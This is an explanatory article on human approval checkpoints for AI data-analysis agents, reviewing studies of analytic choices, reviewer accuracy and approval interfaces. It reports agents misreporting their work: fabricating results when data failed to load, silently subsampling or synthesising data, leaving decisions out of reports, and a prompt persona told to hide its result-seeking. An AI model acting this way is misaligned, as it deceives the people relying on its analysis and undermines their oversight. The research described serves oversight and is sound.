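# Human sign-off on the decisions an AI agent makes in a data analysis

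## What a sign-off checkpoint is, and which decisions it shows

An AI agent for data analysis is a language-model system that takes a dataset and a question, plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and reports a result. Along the way it makes analytic decisions, such as which rows to leave out, whether to take the logarithm of a variable, or which model to fit. An analytic decision is a choice that could reasonably have gone another way and that can change the answer. The final answer rarely shows these decisions. Human analysts face the same kinds of choices and often make different ones. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, at least five independent analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance.

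A sign-off checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until a person has approved, edited or rejected what it shows. The sign-off is the recorded approval of a named person. Stopping lets that person change the analysis before later steps depend on it, and recording the name makes someone accountable for the choice.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes two AI research assistants, Carl and Zochi, that wait for a human expert at three checkpoints: before the experiments begin, before the write-up begins, and once the write-up is done. Most choices about the data are made between the first and second checkpoints, so the expert sees them together at the second, in whatever form the assistant presents them.

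### An invented example

In this made-up example, an agent receives the reaction times of 200 people, 100 of whom had a treatment, and has to determine whether the treatment makes people faster. The times have a long tail, so the agent drops the 12 people slower than two seconds, which is an ordinary cleaning step. The dropped people average 2.6 seconds in both groups.

| Group | People dropped | Mean of those left | Mean with everyone kept |
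|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 10 | 0.80 s | 0.98 s |
| Control | 2 | 0.85 s | 0.885 s |

If the twelve people are excluded, the treated group looks 0.05 seconds faster than the control group. If they are included, it looks 0.095 seconds slower. Ten of them are in the treated group, and their times of 2.6 seconds raise its mean from 0.80 to 0.98, while the other two barely change the control mean. The code runs without error either way and has no bug for a test to find.

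The right answer depends on why those people were slow. If they looked away from the screen, dropping them is sensible, although somebody should still ask why ten of the twelve were in one group. If the treatment makes a minority of people very slow, the agent has deleted the effect the study was meant to detect. The data file may well not show which explanation is correct, but the person who ran the experiment might know, which is the reason for stopping to ask.

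What the agent shows at a checkpoint affects whether a reviewer can spot a problem. "Removed 12 outliers (6% of sample)" gives a reviewer no reason to object. "Removed 12 people slower than 2 s: 10 treated, 2 control" shows that the removals fall mostly on the treated group, which could bias the comparison. Adding the group means with and without those 12 people would make the problem clearer, but a reviewer who can see which option gives the result they want may choose it for that reason. This is the argument for getting approval before anyone has seen results.

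### Logs, automatic checks and sign-off

The trace is the agent's record of its steps, code, intermediate results and stated reasons. Keeping this record is called logging, and it doesn't require anyone to read the trace. A person can read it in an after-the-run review, but by then it is too late to stop the analysis midway.

Traces are still worth having, because a reviewer can detect little without one. Luo and colleagues gave a synthetic task to two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research from start to finish, then had a language model judge whether the resulting work contained methodological flaws. The language model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Both research systems had occasionally subsampled the data they received, or generated synthetic data of their own, without mentioning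 it in the paper. The language model reads everything it receives, so its accuracy is better evidence of how much information a trace holds than of how much a busy person would find in it.

An automatic check is a program or a second model that passes or fails the work, with no person deciding. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) built one for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* because, in pilot runs, a faulty setup kept some agents from opening the data files, and those agents wrote confident reports with made-up results. A second model that reads the full transcript, as their auditor did, can catch that. In under 1% of analyses, an agent declared a hypothesis supported when its own estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. The auditor did not consistently catch these errors, so the researchers fixed them with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. Checks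 of this kind suit questions with a fixed answer, but they could not work out why the twelve people in the invented example were slow.

Sign-off differs from both in that a person has to act before the work continues. The person may still rubber-stamp the decision, meaning they approve it without the checking that could have led them to refuse.

To find out how well people do at this, researchers measure the detection rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers flag, and count false alarms, which are sound decisions that reviewers flag as wrong. Suppose (invented figures again) that an experimenter hides 10 wrong decisions among 50, and a reviewer flags 6 of the wrong ones and 8 of the 40 sound ones. The detection rate is 60%, with 8 false alarms. The detection rate means little without the false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. Both measures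 also require someone who knows which decisions are wrong, and nobody knows this for the many analytic decisions that are choices between two defensible options.

### Six kinds of decision, and what a reviewer needs to know

The kinds of decision below are close to the headings that Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used to summarise analyses for their reviewers in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Each kind takes different knowledge to judge.

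Exclusions come first because they are the easiest decisions to approve without scrutiny. To judge one, a reviewer has to know what made the records unusual, how many each group loses, and whether the rule uses the outcome, as the two-second cut-off does. Dropping every row with missing values is also an exclusion, and often a large one.

Transforming a variable changes the scale on which effects are measured. Taking logarithms of reaction times, for example, replaces differences in seconds with ratios and reduces the influence of very slow responses. The reviewer must know which scale the research question needs and how the agent handled values that can't be transformed. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an agent must drop zeros, add a constant or choose another method. In one of the datasets that Bertran and colleagues used, agents differed on how to handle zeros, among other points.

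Judging how the outcome is defined takes more knowledge of the subject than of statistics. "Reaction time" might be measured to the first key press or to the first correct one. The same goes for the variable that is supposed to cause the outcome. Miao and colleagues had agents study whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, and let them measure immigration as the stock of migrants in a country or as the flow of new arrivals. After adjustment for the other choices, using stocks multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 0.11, and using flows multiplied them by 5.3. Both are reasonable readings of "immigration", so a reviewer needs to know which one the question was about.

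To review covariates, the variables that a model adjusts for, the reviewer needs to know the causal order. The model must adjust for a common cause of treatment and outcome, but adjusting for something that the treatment changed can remove part of the effect. An agent can read the column names but may be unable to tell which measurement came first. Covariates that should be in the model but are not are also easy to miss, because a checkpoint that lists the model's covariates does not show them.

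To judge a statistical model, a reviewer has to know how the data arose: whether the outcome is a yes or no, whether the same people appear repeatedly, and whether countries differ in ways unrelated to the question. The agent's own reasons may not help much. Miao and colleagues show two agents, one with an anti-immigration persona and one with a pro-immigration persona, interpreting nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The first took it as evidence that immigration reduces welfare support, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and switched to a model that removes them. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would probably approve it.

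The treatment of uncertainty determines how wide the interval around an estimate is, and to check it the reviewer must know which observations are independent of one another. A soccer player who meets fifty referees contributes fifty rows, but those rows are not independent because they all describe one player. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow but may not change the estimate, so a reviewer who looks only at the size of the effect can miss this choice. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 204 agent analyses of one soccer dataset from the study by Bertran and colleagues and estimated how much each choice contributed to the verdict. How the agent computed standard errors had nearly three times the weight of the next-highest choice. The agents had not picked their methods at random, so this is only an association.

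### How far the choices move the conclusion

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* is the largest test of how such choices affect results when agents make them unsupervised. Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one dataset and one hypothesis and let it work alone from raw data to written report. The first of three tasks was to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. In 2018, 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of this bias. The second task used a randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, to test whether AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer. The third used American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy positions. The researchers specified in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, so that agents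 could not disagree merely because they were answering different questions.

They varied the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and the persona, meaning the attitude that the prompt gave the agent. One persona was neutral, one was sceptical of the hypothesis, and one was convinced of it. The fourth was told to search for the most favourable defensible analysis, and the fifth was told to do so by any means and not mention it in the report.

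Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed screening, which required a favourable verdict from the auditor and a complete set of reported results. Screening removed 18% of the runs by Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. It removed 21% to 23% of runs for the three milder personas and more than half for the two that sought confirmation. Many of the Qwen failures were basic errors, such as truncated reports and misidentified variables.

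Among the runs that survived, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the coding trial. Changing the model also shifted the results. Bertran and colleagues then compared runs from these two personas and found that the choices associated with the difference varied by dataset. On the election surveys, the sceptics mostly used the survey weights, while the confirmation-seekers favoured simpler unweighted models. On the soccer data, the sceptics frequently grouped standard errors by player. On the coding trial, the confirmation-seekers removed statistical outliers substantially more often, which is the same kind of choice as the two-second cut-off, but in real data.

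Few people instruct an agent to get a result at any cost, but milder prompts can also affect what it reports. Miao and colleagues gave agents prompts that stated a belief about immigration in a short paragraph and otherwise asked for rigorous analysis, without requesting any particular finding. Agents given opposite beliefs still reported different effects, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposite views who analyzed the same data.

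*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It ran Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, on an immigration and social-policy question that many human teams had also analysed. Giving the agents an anti-immigration prior changed their methods but not the aggregate estimates or the final verdicts. This may differ from what Miao and colleagues found because their agents tried more models. They made each agent fit 100 candidate models over ten rounds and then pick one, and the opposing camps were nearly identical in the first round and diverged afterwards. If that is the explanation, a reviewer should ask how many models an agent tried before it reported.

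### Which decisions reach the screen

Someone or something must identify a decision before anyone can sign off on it. Bertran and colleagues identified decisions after the runs had finished. Two of them, working separately with language models, listed the decisions for each dataset. They merged the two lists and used the result to code every run from its script and report. The list for the soccer runs had 21 slots, and Balaji and colleagues note that 33% of the 1,120 items extracted from those runs fitted none of them.

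Their own system, ForkSCOPE, works from the code, without a checklist. In the 204 agent analyses and 19 by human teams, it found 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, and grouped them into 317 distinct questions. Only 17 of those questions were both common (they arose in at least a quarter of the analyses) and seriously contested. Someone designing a checklist would be unlikely to think of some of the widespread choices, such as switching off all warnings or searching through models in code that the agent did not hand over.

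The agent's report is no safer a guide than a checklist to the decisions that need review. Balaji and colleagues found that 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text. That rate roughly doubled when they used a different model to do the reading, and they have not established which model's reading is more accurate. A checkpoint that shows only the agent's summary would miss all of these decisions. A checkpoint that shows every decision in the code would list about 18 items for a fairly simple question, most of them settled conventions, so whoever builds the checkpoint ends up choosing what the reviewer sees.

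Approving a detailed specification beforehand helps, up to a point. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw fit. The estimates clustered around the team's original figure. The remaining spread came from choices that the team's description did not cover, which the agents made themselves.

The hardest thing to show on a sign-off screen is what the agent tried and discarded. Miao and colleagues gave summaries of 40 of their agents' analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, three to each summary. For 31 of the 40, a majority of the three found no major methodological error. The reviewers had no particular reason to find one, because each summary described one model in the detail a published paper would give and left out the other 99 the agent had fitted before choosing it.

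## How analysts check an AI's analysis: observation and surveys

The doctoral reviewers in that test had only a short summary of each analysis. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave people far more material and watched how they used it. Their 22 participants worked at one large software company and had experience of analysing data, though only two were data scientists or data analysts by job title. Ten were program managers, 11 worked mainly in spreadsheets, and 13 rated themselves no more than "somewhat comfortable" with programming. A company choosing someone to approve an agent's analysis would probably have a similar mix of people to choose from.

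The researchers told every participant that an intern had given an AI assistant a dataset and a question, and did not know whether to believe the answer. The participant had to decide whether the answer was right and, if it wasn't, say why. Sessions were held over video call and lasted about an hour, with about 40 minutes for the tasks, and participants talked aloud as they worked. They could not ask the assistant follow-up questions, because the researchers wanted to observe checking separately from prompt writing.

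The errors in the study by Gu and colleagues were the AI's own. The researchers took questions that data scientists had written for a benchmark, picked 50 that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and gave them to Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool for writing and running analysis code, which also failed on 22 of them. The study had ten tasks, eight with a wrong answer and two with a right one, and the researchers left the assistant's explanation and code unedited.

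The left half of the screen showed the assistant's explanation in plain language, with the code behind a button. The right half showed the original data, the intermediate tables and the result, all of which participants could sort and filter, plus a summary of the values in every column. The researchers added the intermediate tables themselves, often splitting one line of the assistant's code into several steps so that participants could inspect a table for each step.

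### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Gu and colleagues sorted people's checks into two kinds by purpose. Someone checking the procedure wants to know what the AI did, so they read the explanation and the code and compare the steps with the ones they would have taken. Someone checking the data wants to know whether the numbers make sense, so they look for odd values, try to work out what the result should be, and compare. A person who opens an intermediate table to see whether a filter worked is still checking the procedure, even though they are looking at data.

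Most participants worked on two or three tasks, for a total of 52 checking sessions, 39 of them on a wrong answer. In 41 sessions, the person began with the procedure. In 31 cases, someone had noticed a possible problem but had not yet reached a verdict. In 17 of those cases, they turned to the data next, and in 13 of the 17 they had been examining the procedure until then.

So the data check tended to come second, and a suspicion often prompted it. In just over half of the sessions (27 of 52), nobody ever made the data their main concern, although people regularly glanced at a table to confirm a step. This order weakens sign-off, because a person who starts from the AI's account of its own work is well placed to notice an odd step but may miss that a series of sensible steps answers the wrong question.

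### Units, products and a missing brand

One task asked how many items bought in November were returned to the seller. Each row of the data was an order, with a date, a product code, a quantity and a status. The AI added up the quantities, but the intended answer was the number of distinct products, as a longer description at the side of the screen explained. In a worked example from Gu and colleagues, the AI answers 5 and the right answer is 2.

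The code for this has no bug, and "items" can mean units or products, much as "immigration" could mean a stock of migrants or a flow. The difference shows in the quantity column, where values run from 1 to 4. Some orders contain several units of one product, so the sum of units is higher than the count of products. To catch the mistake, a checker has to see that the AI used this column and compare that choice with the stated goal. Two of the four people who worked on the task noticed a possible problem.

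Another task was to find the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. The catalogue also has a brand named "Nivea Men", which the AI left out. This is an omission, something the analysis should have included but did not. The five products in the answer are all plausible, and the missing ones appear in neither the answer nor the code, so an analyst can find them only in the original table.

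All four people who worked on the task noticed a possible problem. One of them, P1, began with the procedure and then saw that more than five items in the original table had a rating of 5, while the AI's top five included lower ratings. Because of this mismatch, P1 went back through the intermediate tables and the code, and found the second brand in the tables. P5 realised that the AI had not considered "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table by brand and looked up specific products to confirm it. Both needed the full data, with working filters, next to the AI's answer. A checkpoint that shows only the rows the agent kept would hide this kind of error.

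### Reassured by the explanation

Some people read the AI's account carefully and still believed a wrong answer. P15, a program manager who worked in spreadsheets every day, worked on the question about November returns. P15 went through the original data by hand, then used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The result table matched, so P15 accepted it. But P15's expectation was based on the AI's interpretation of the question, so the match showed only that the code did what the explanation described.

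P17 was a software engineer with 15 years' experience who was very comfortable with code. The task was to find the city with the most incoming flights and count the flights per airline one week before departure. The AI filtered in the wrong order and counted booking rows instead of distinct flights. P17 was sceptical of the result table at first because it showed so little, but after comparing it with the explanation, the code and the data, concluded that it "looked more or less correct".

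The other four people on the flights task all noticed a problem. Two of them, P4 and P8, saw from the explanation that the steps were in the wrong order. P10, who had no experience with Python, thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and began to investigate. On this one task, P10's general knowledge helped more than P17's ability to read the code.

A quick check of the numbers can mislead in the same way. One task asked for a table of shows by genre and language, in percentages. P19, a finance manager, proposed checking whether the percentages for each genre added up to 100 across the languages. The AI's table would pass this check, but according to the researchers it was wrong, because the percentages should have added up to 100 across the genres for each language. The intern's prompt had asked for a share "of the total number of shows within each genre", which arguably fits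 the AI's version better. A checker could therefore find fault with the table only by going back to the longer statement of the goal.

### How often people noticed a problem

Gu and colleagues do not report a detection rate, and readers can't calculate one from the appendix. The appendix lists every session step by step, but the last step has the same label whether the person judged the answer right or wrong. Three sessions ended without a verdict.

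The appendix marks each moment when someone noticed a possible problem. The table below tallies these marks, since the paper gives no tally of its own.

| What the AI got wrong | Sessions | Sessions in which the person noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Left out "Nivea Men" | 4 | 4 |
| Cleaned messy TV frequencies but overlooked correct values in other columns | 4 | 4 |
| Took a column that flags the year 2021 for the hotel's rank in 2021 | 6 | 5 |
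| Mentioned bad film budgets but kept them in | 5 | 4 |
| Filtered flights in the wrong order and counted bookings | 5 | 4 |
| Took the lowest fare where the question meant the lowest average fare | 6 | 3 |
| Counted units instead of products | 4 | 2 |
| Calculated percentages in the wrong direction | 5 | 2 |
| Nothing (two tasks) | 13 | 6 |

People noticed something in 28 of the 39 sessions with an error (72%) and in 6 of the 13 sessions without one (46%), a smaller gap than one would hope. Neither figure is a rate of correct verdicts, because a person may notice something harmless in a wrong analysis and miss the real mistake, and those who hesitated over a correct answer may well have accepted it.

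People noticed a possible problem more often when the AI misread the data than when it misread the prompt. Gu and colleagues classified three of the errors purely as misreadings of the data (the brand, the TV frequencies and the hotel ranks), and people noticed a possible problem in 13 of those 14 sessions. They classified two as misreadings of the prompt (the fares and the units), and people noticed a possible problem in 5 of those 10 sessions. This is only a hint, because the numbers are tiny, the tasks differed in many other respects, and different people did them. If the difference holds up, it is a concern for sign-off, because a human approver is supposed to know what the question means.

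In the hotel task, Code Interpreter introduced its guess about the column with the word "Assuming", and P4 and P12 both found the mistake by reading that explanation. Gu and colleagues say that people often noticed errors faster in tasks where the AI stated its assumptions. They did not deliberately vary whether it did so, and those tasks may simply have been easier. Still, asking an agent to list its assumptions at a checkpoint takes little effort and gives a reviewer specific claims to test.

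### What the set-up made easier and harder

Gu and colleagues included an error in the tutorial to make participants vigilant, and told them that code can run and still be based on a misreading of the data or the prompt. Three-quarters of the sessions then involved an error. Someone who approves agents' work every week and finds most of it sound has much less reason to look hard. The participants could also take as long as they liked over a task, within the hour, and a researcher prompted them to keep talking if they fell silent, which probably made them more thorough too.

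Unfamiliar data had the opposite effect. Every participant had to learn what the columns meant before checking anything, while someone who had run the shop would have known about "Nivea Men" from the start. The researchers answered questions about the data and removed columns from the more complicated datasets, which made the tables tidier than real ones.

The study's largest limitation for sign-off is its choice of tasks. All ten were queries that involved filtering and grouping rows, counting or averaging them, and ranking the result. Each had an answer the researchers could call right or wrong. No participant had to make a modelling choice, such as which covariates belong in a regression or how to group standard errors. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether someone who notices a missing brand would also notice a missing confounder.

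The models are also old. Code Interpreter was a 2023 product, and the researchers chose questions that it and GPT-4 had failed. A current agent would presumably get many of them right, but it would also produce analyses with many more steps to follow. How people check, from the procedure to the data, seems more likely to apply to current agents than how often they noticed an error.

### Researchers checking their own work

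People who check their own analysis at their own desk get no warning from an experimenter. In *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025) watched 20 scientists, most of them graduate students at one university, continue their existing work. Scientists often analyse data in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and notes. Eleven of the scientists used AI-generated code during the observation.

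Those who put ChatGPT's code into their notebooks all read it first, and all but one then ran it to check that it did what they needed. Reading the code helps only if the reader understands it. A neuroscience student who asked ChatGPT to explain some code from an example said she did not know the code well enough to tell whether ChatGPT had got it wrong.

Huang and colleagues explain that scientists have few better options for much of this work. Software engineers write unit tests, small programs that compare a function's output with a known correct answer, but a data analyst usually doesn't know the correct answer in advance. One participant said that he could not write such tests for his analysis and instead judged it by whether the distribution of the data looked right.

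Two incidents from the same sessions suggest that analysts' checking can lapse even without AI. One student converted a column of categories to numbers, confirmed that the conversion had worked, and then converted three more columns without checking them because the first had worked. Another student copied a piece of code and forgot to update a variable. He noticed that a plot looked wrong and fixed the mistake, but later he made the same mistake again and did not notice.

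Huang and colleagues covered the familiar data and real work that Gu and colleagues left out, but they studied notebooks in general and saw AI use only in passing. They had no list of the errors in each person's notebook, so they could not count what people missed. In a smaller Microsoft study, *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), 15 participants worked on data analysis with the chatbot Bing Chat. Checking the results was one of the main difficulties, along with phrasing the request and supplying the context.

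### What researchers report doing

Observation is slow, and a survey can reach many more people. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected 527 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all at American universities. Each person described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. They sorted the 506 accounts that had enough detail into categories.

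| How the person checked the output | Share of the 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

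An account could mention several checks, but about half (49.2%) mentioned only one. Some people who "ran the code" tried it on cases where they knew the answer, and others only made sure that it produced no error message. In data analysis, a run without errors is weak evidence that the code is correct, because code that drops the wrong twelve people also runs without errors.

People who had used AI to prepare data, the most common task, usually did somewhat more than run the code. Only 26 of those 121 accounts mentioned no other check. One person tested the generated code on two small data files they had made, whose correct output was easy to work out. For statistical analysis, 7 of 55 accounts mentioned only running the code. One respondent tried the code on a small dataset for which they already had the regression result. Others checked that a matrix that should be symmetric was symmetric,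 or that the values were on the right scale. Many respondents already knew which analysis they wanted and needed help with an unfamiliar software package, but some asked the tool which method would suit their data.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between the person and the tool from checks that bring in outside evidence. The first kind includes running the code, looking at the output and asking the same AI to explain itself. The second includes a hand calculation, an existing implementation and a colleague's opinion. This distinction explains what went wrong for P15, who built an expectation from the AI's explanation and compared the AI's result with it, so all the evidence came from the same source. In the survey, checks that bring in outside evidence are less common, and asking a second person is among the rarest. For most of these researchers, sign-off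 by someone other than the person who asked for the analysis would be a new habit.

Respondents rated their confidence in evaluating the AI's output from 1 to 5. Their ratings barely correlated with the number of checks they named (0.05), and no particular check was associated with significantly higher confidence after correction for multiple comparisons. Confidence in the evaluation did correlate with confidence in the tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task unaided (0.30). If a checkpoint asks reviewers how sure they are, their answers may therefore reflect how much they trust the agent rather than how they checked its work.

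The reported checks did not differ much by years of programming experience either, in kind or in number. Trust did differ with experience. People with less than about four years tended to rate the AI above themselves for the task, and those with more tended to rate themselves higher.

These findings rest on what people remembered and chose to write. O'Brien and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, since someone who writes "I ran it" may also have compared the numbers with what they expected. They also admit that respondents may have exaggerated their diligence, which would make the counts too high. The survey cannot show whether any of the checks worked, because nobody examined the code. It was conducted in July and August 2025, when only seven of the 506 respondents named the agent Claude Code as their main tool. An agent can run its own code and fix what fails before anyone sees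 it, so a person who relies on "it ran" has no check at all.

### Suggesting other choices to an analyst

Checking the steps an AI took is easier than thinking of the ones it could have taken instead. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) studied help with thinking of alternatives. They ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which participants use what looks like an automatic system while a hidden experimenter operates it. Thirteen practising analysts worked on the soccer red-card question in a notebook while suggestions from the assistant appeared. The experimenter, with help from language models, chose what to suggest and when.

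The suggestions dealt more with planning, meaning which decisions to make, than with writing the code. To find useful ones, Gu and colleagues reviewed 15 publications on how people analyse data and compared the choices of 29 human teams that had analysed the same dataset. One suggestion was to adjust for the player's age, and another was a reminder to look for missing values. Such a suggestion shows an alternative to an analyst who may not have known there was a decision to make, and the analyst can then accept or refuse it.

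The analysts could benefit from such suggestions, but how helpful they found one depended on its timing and on how much they already knew about statistics and the subject. Gu and colleagues also found that the assistant's suggestions, which were meant to make the analysis more methodical and robust, conflicted with the analysts' aim of working fast and finishing.

The study had 13 participants and a human chose the suggestions, so it is better evidence of how analysts react than of what an automatic system could achieve. The roles were also the reverse of those at a checkpoint, because the person did the analysis and the assistant raised the doubts. But analysts probably still want to finish when the agent has done the work and only the approval is left.

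## Interfaces that stop for approval, and their user trials

An agent produces a long stream of text, code and output, and the interface has to divide it into items that an analyst can accept, change or refuse. Systems built for this purpose follow roughly the same sequence. The model writes out its assumptions about the data and the question, and pairs each one with a proposed action. The screen shows the pairs as editable text, and the agent waits. Once the analyst is satisfied, the model writes the code and the system runs it. If the analyst later changes an earlier item, the system regenerates whatever depends on it.

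In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) built two tools that stop for approval and compared them with an ordinary chat. To find out what goes wrong in the chat, they first had fifteen people at their research institute, all regular users of Python notebooks, spend about an hour each analysing a dataset with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran its code. Each person cleaned a survey about food, merged five years of national happiness scores, looked for patterns in Airbnb listings, or trained a model to predict heart disease. In 36 of their 301 prompts, about one in eight, they were correcting something the AI had assumed.

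Those 36 include only the assumptions that somebody noticed. Participants often had to read the AI's code to work out what it had assumed. A session contained 20 replies on average, and a typical reply had 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. People lost track of assumptions that had piled up over earlier replies and asked for an undo button. One participant gave up on repairing the data cleaning and told the AI to ignore it and start from scratch.

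### Phasewise and Stepwise

In Phasewise, a person approves the whole plan before any code runs (plan-level approval), while in Stepwise, the person approves each step in turn (step-level approval).

Phasewise opens with a list of the columns the model selected as relevant. Each column appears with the model's assumptions about it, such as its units or sorting order, and the person can call up its summary statistics. The person can also delete columns or add ones the model left out. The full dataset opens with the chosen columns highlighted, which gives some protection against omissions because the unchosen columns are visible too. The next screen shows a plan in ordinary language, with tick boxes for optional steps. The model writes the code for the whole task only after the person accepts the plan, and the code runs immediately.

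Stepwise cuts the task into subgoals, such as cleaning a column or drawing a plot. For each one, it shows a short list of assumptions and actions, waits for approval, then writes and runs the code for that subgoal alone before proposing the next. The person sees only one subgoal ahead, which four participants in the later trial disliked.

For both tools, Kazemitabaar and colleagues instructed the model (GPT-4 Turbo) to write each item in a fixed format, an assumption followed by a dash and an action, so that a program could turn every item into an editable box. The program stores the boxes as a tree. To produce the next box, it sends the model everything on the path from the start of the analysis to that point, so an edited assumption becomes part of the instructions for all the work below it.

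An edit therefore affects only what comes after it. When someone changes an earlier box, the tool regenerates the later ones and keeps the old version in a separate tab. This is called branching, and it lets the person switch between the two versions. The regenerated version loses any corrections the person had already made further down. One participant was surprised to find this, and others avoided editing early assumptions because they did not want to redo later work. A reviewer who finds a mistake near the start of an analysis therefore has a reason not to fix it.

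The model's code also sometimes appeared not to follow an edited assumption. Because the code may not match the text a person approved, they still have to check the code or the table it produces.

### The reaction-time example on a Stepwise screen

The agent in the invented reaction-time study, which dropped everyone slower than two seconds, would reach that decision early, at a subgoal such as "Prepare the reaction times". A Stepwise screen might show the reviewer these items, with a button to go ahead:

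| Assumption | Action |
|---|---|
| The "group" column contains only "treated" and "control" | Use it to split the 200 people |
| The "time" column is in seconds, with one value per person | Use it without conversion |
| Times above 2 s are lapses of attention | Remove those rows |

The last row is a claim about people, which whoever ran the experiment may be able to judge. But the screen does not show how many people the rule removes or which group they come from, because no code has run yet. If the reviewer goes ahead, the code produces a table of 188 rows. Unless the code also prints the split, the reviewer still cannot see that the rule removed ten treated people and two controls.

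The reviewer can still find this out by asking in the side panel that both tools have for questions about the data. The panel runs its own code and leaves the main analysis untouched. Typing "How many people over 2 s are in each group?" would return the 10 and the 2. But the reviewer has to think of the question. A better checkpoint for exclusions would run this count automatically and show the result next to the proposed action.

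If the reviewer immediately changes the action to "keep all rows", no tab preserves the agent's original proposal, because Stepwise doesn't create a branch for an edit to the newest box. If the reviewer instead approves the removal, sees the group means, and then goes back to change the action, there are two tabs with opposite results. This is convenient for exploring data, but it is the situation that approval before results is meant to prevent, so a sign-off record would need to include both versions and note which results the reviewer had seen before choosing.

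The wording of the item matters too. In *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, Zhu (2026) argues that an agent should ask people about the world they know and work out the statistical consequences itself. For example, it could ask whether the same person can appear twice, rather than whether observations are independent. In another of Zhu's examples, someone wants to know whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more, and the pattern depends on a few days with very few recorded steps. The agent should ask whether those were quiet days or days when the person took the watch off.

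For the twelve slow participants, the equivalent question is whether anyone saw them look away from the screen or struggle with the task. Learning that nobody kept notes would also be useful, because it means neither option is safe to adopt without reporting the other. Zhu has written an add-on that lets existing agents hold similar consultations about cause and effect, but has not evaluated how well it works.

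### More control, and no clear gain in accuracy

Kazemitabaar and colleagues then tested both tools against a chat version that listed its assumptions as plain text, ran code for the whole task at once and accepted changes only through follow-up prompts. The 18 participants came from a large university and all wrote Python at least weekly. Each completed two tasks with each tool, with 15 minutes per task. One of the tasks was a version of the Nivea question that Gu and colleagues had used.

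To make sure participants had mistakes to find, the researchers picked and altered the data so that each task contained two problems, such as dramas whose genre was "Unknown" or extreme outliers in the number of votes. Then they ran every task ten times on all three tools without human help, and the AI failed every time. They told participants that they were responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. When a participant said the result was correct, the experimenter checked it and gave a hint if a problem remained.

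| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed after the person declared the task done | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean time on completed tasks | 543 s | 658 s | 588 s |

Participants solved 101 of the 108 tasks, but hints told them when an error remained, and a reviewer at a real checkpoint would not have that help. A better guide is the 31 times that someone declared a task finished when it was still wrong, even though the participants were experienced programmers who knew that their job was to check.

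The number of hints fell from 13 with the chat to 8 with Stepwise, as expected if stopping helps, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.606). Stepwise had the most unfinished tasks, though seven failures are too few to compare. The times did not differ significantly. The trial leaves open whether step-by-step approval reduces errors, since with 18 people it could have detected only a large effect.

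Participants reported significantly more control with both new tools than with the chat, and found it easier to step in and fix mistakes. They also found verification easier, although that result only just passed the significance threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings of how easy the AI was to steer and how successful participants felt did not differ significantly. Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that they measured perceived control and say future work should measure actual control. They also acknowledge that participants may favour whichever tool they think the researcher cares about, and took steps to reduce this bias.

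The comments suggest some ways an editable item can help. One participant said they would "just go with it" when the chat's assumptions were fixed, but became more critical when they could edit the assumptions. Another, working on the drama task in Phasewise, saw the "Unknown" genre in the column statistics and corrected the assumption at once. A third asked about an unfamiliar function in the code and learned that it filled missing values with "Unknown". The second and third participants each found a data problem because something on the screen drew their attention to a specific column or line.

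Participants also used the side panel for data questions 82 times, more than any other side feature, and about three-quarters of those questions were attempts to understand the data. In the sessions Gu and colleagues observed, people often never made the data their main concern. A question box beside each step may make people more likely to check the data, though nobody has compared the two settings directly.

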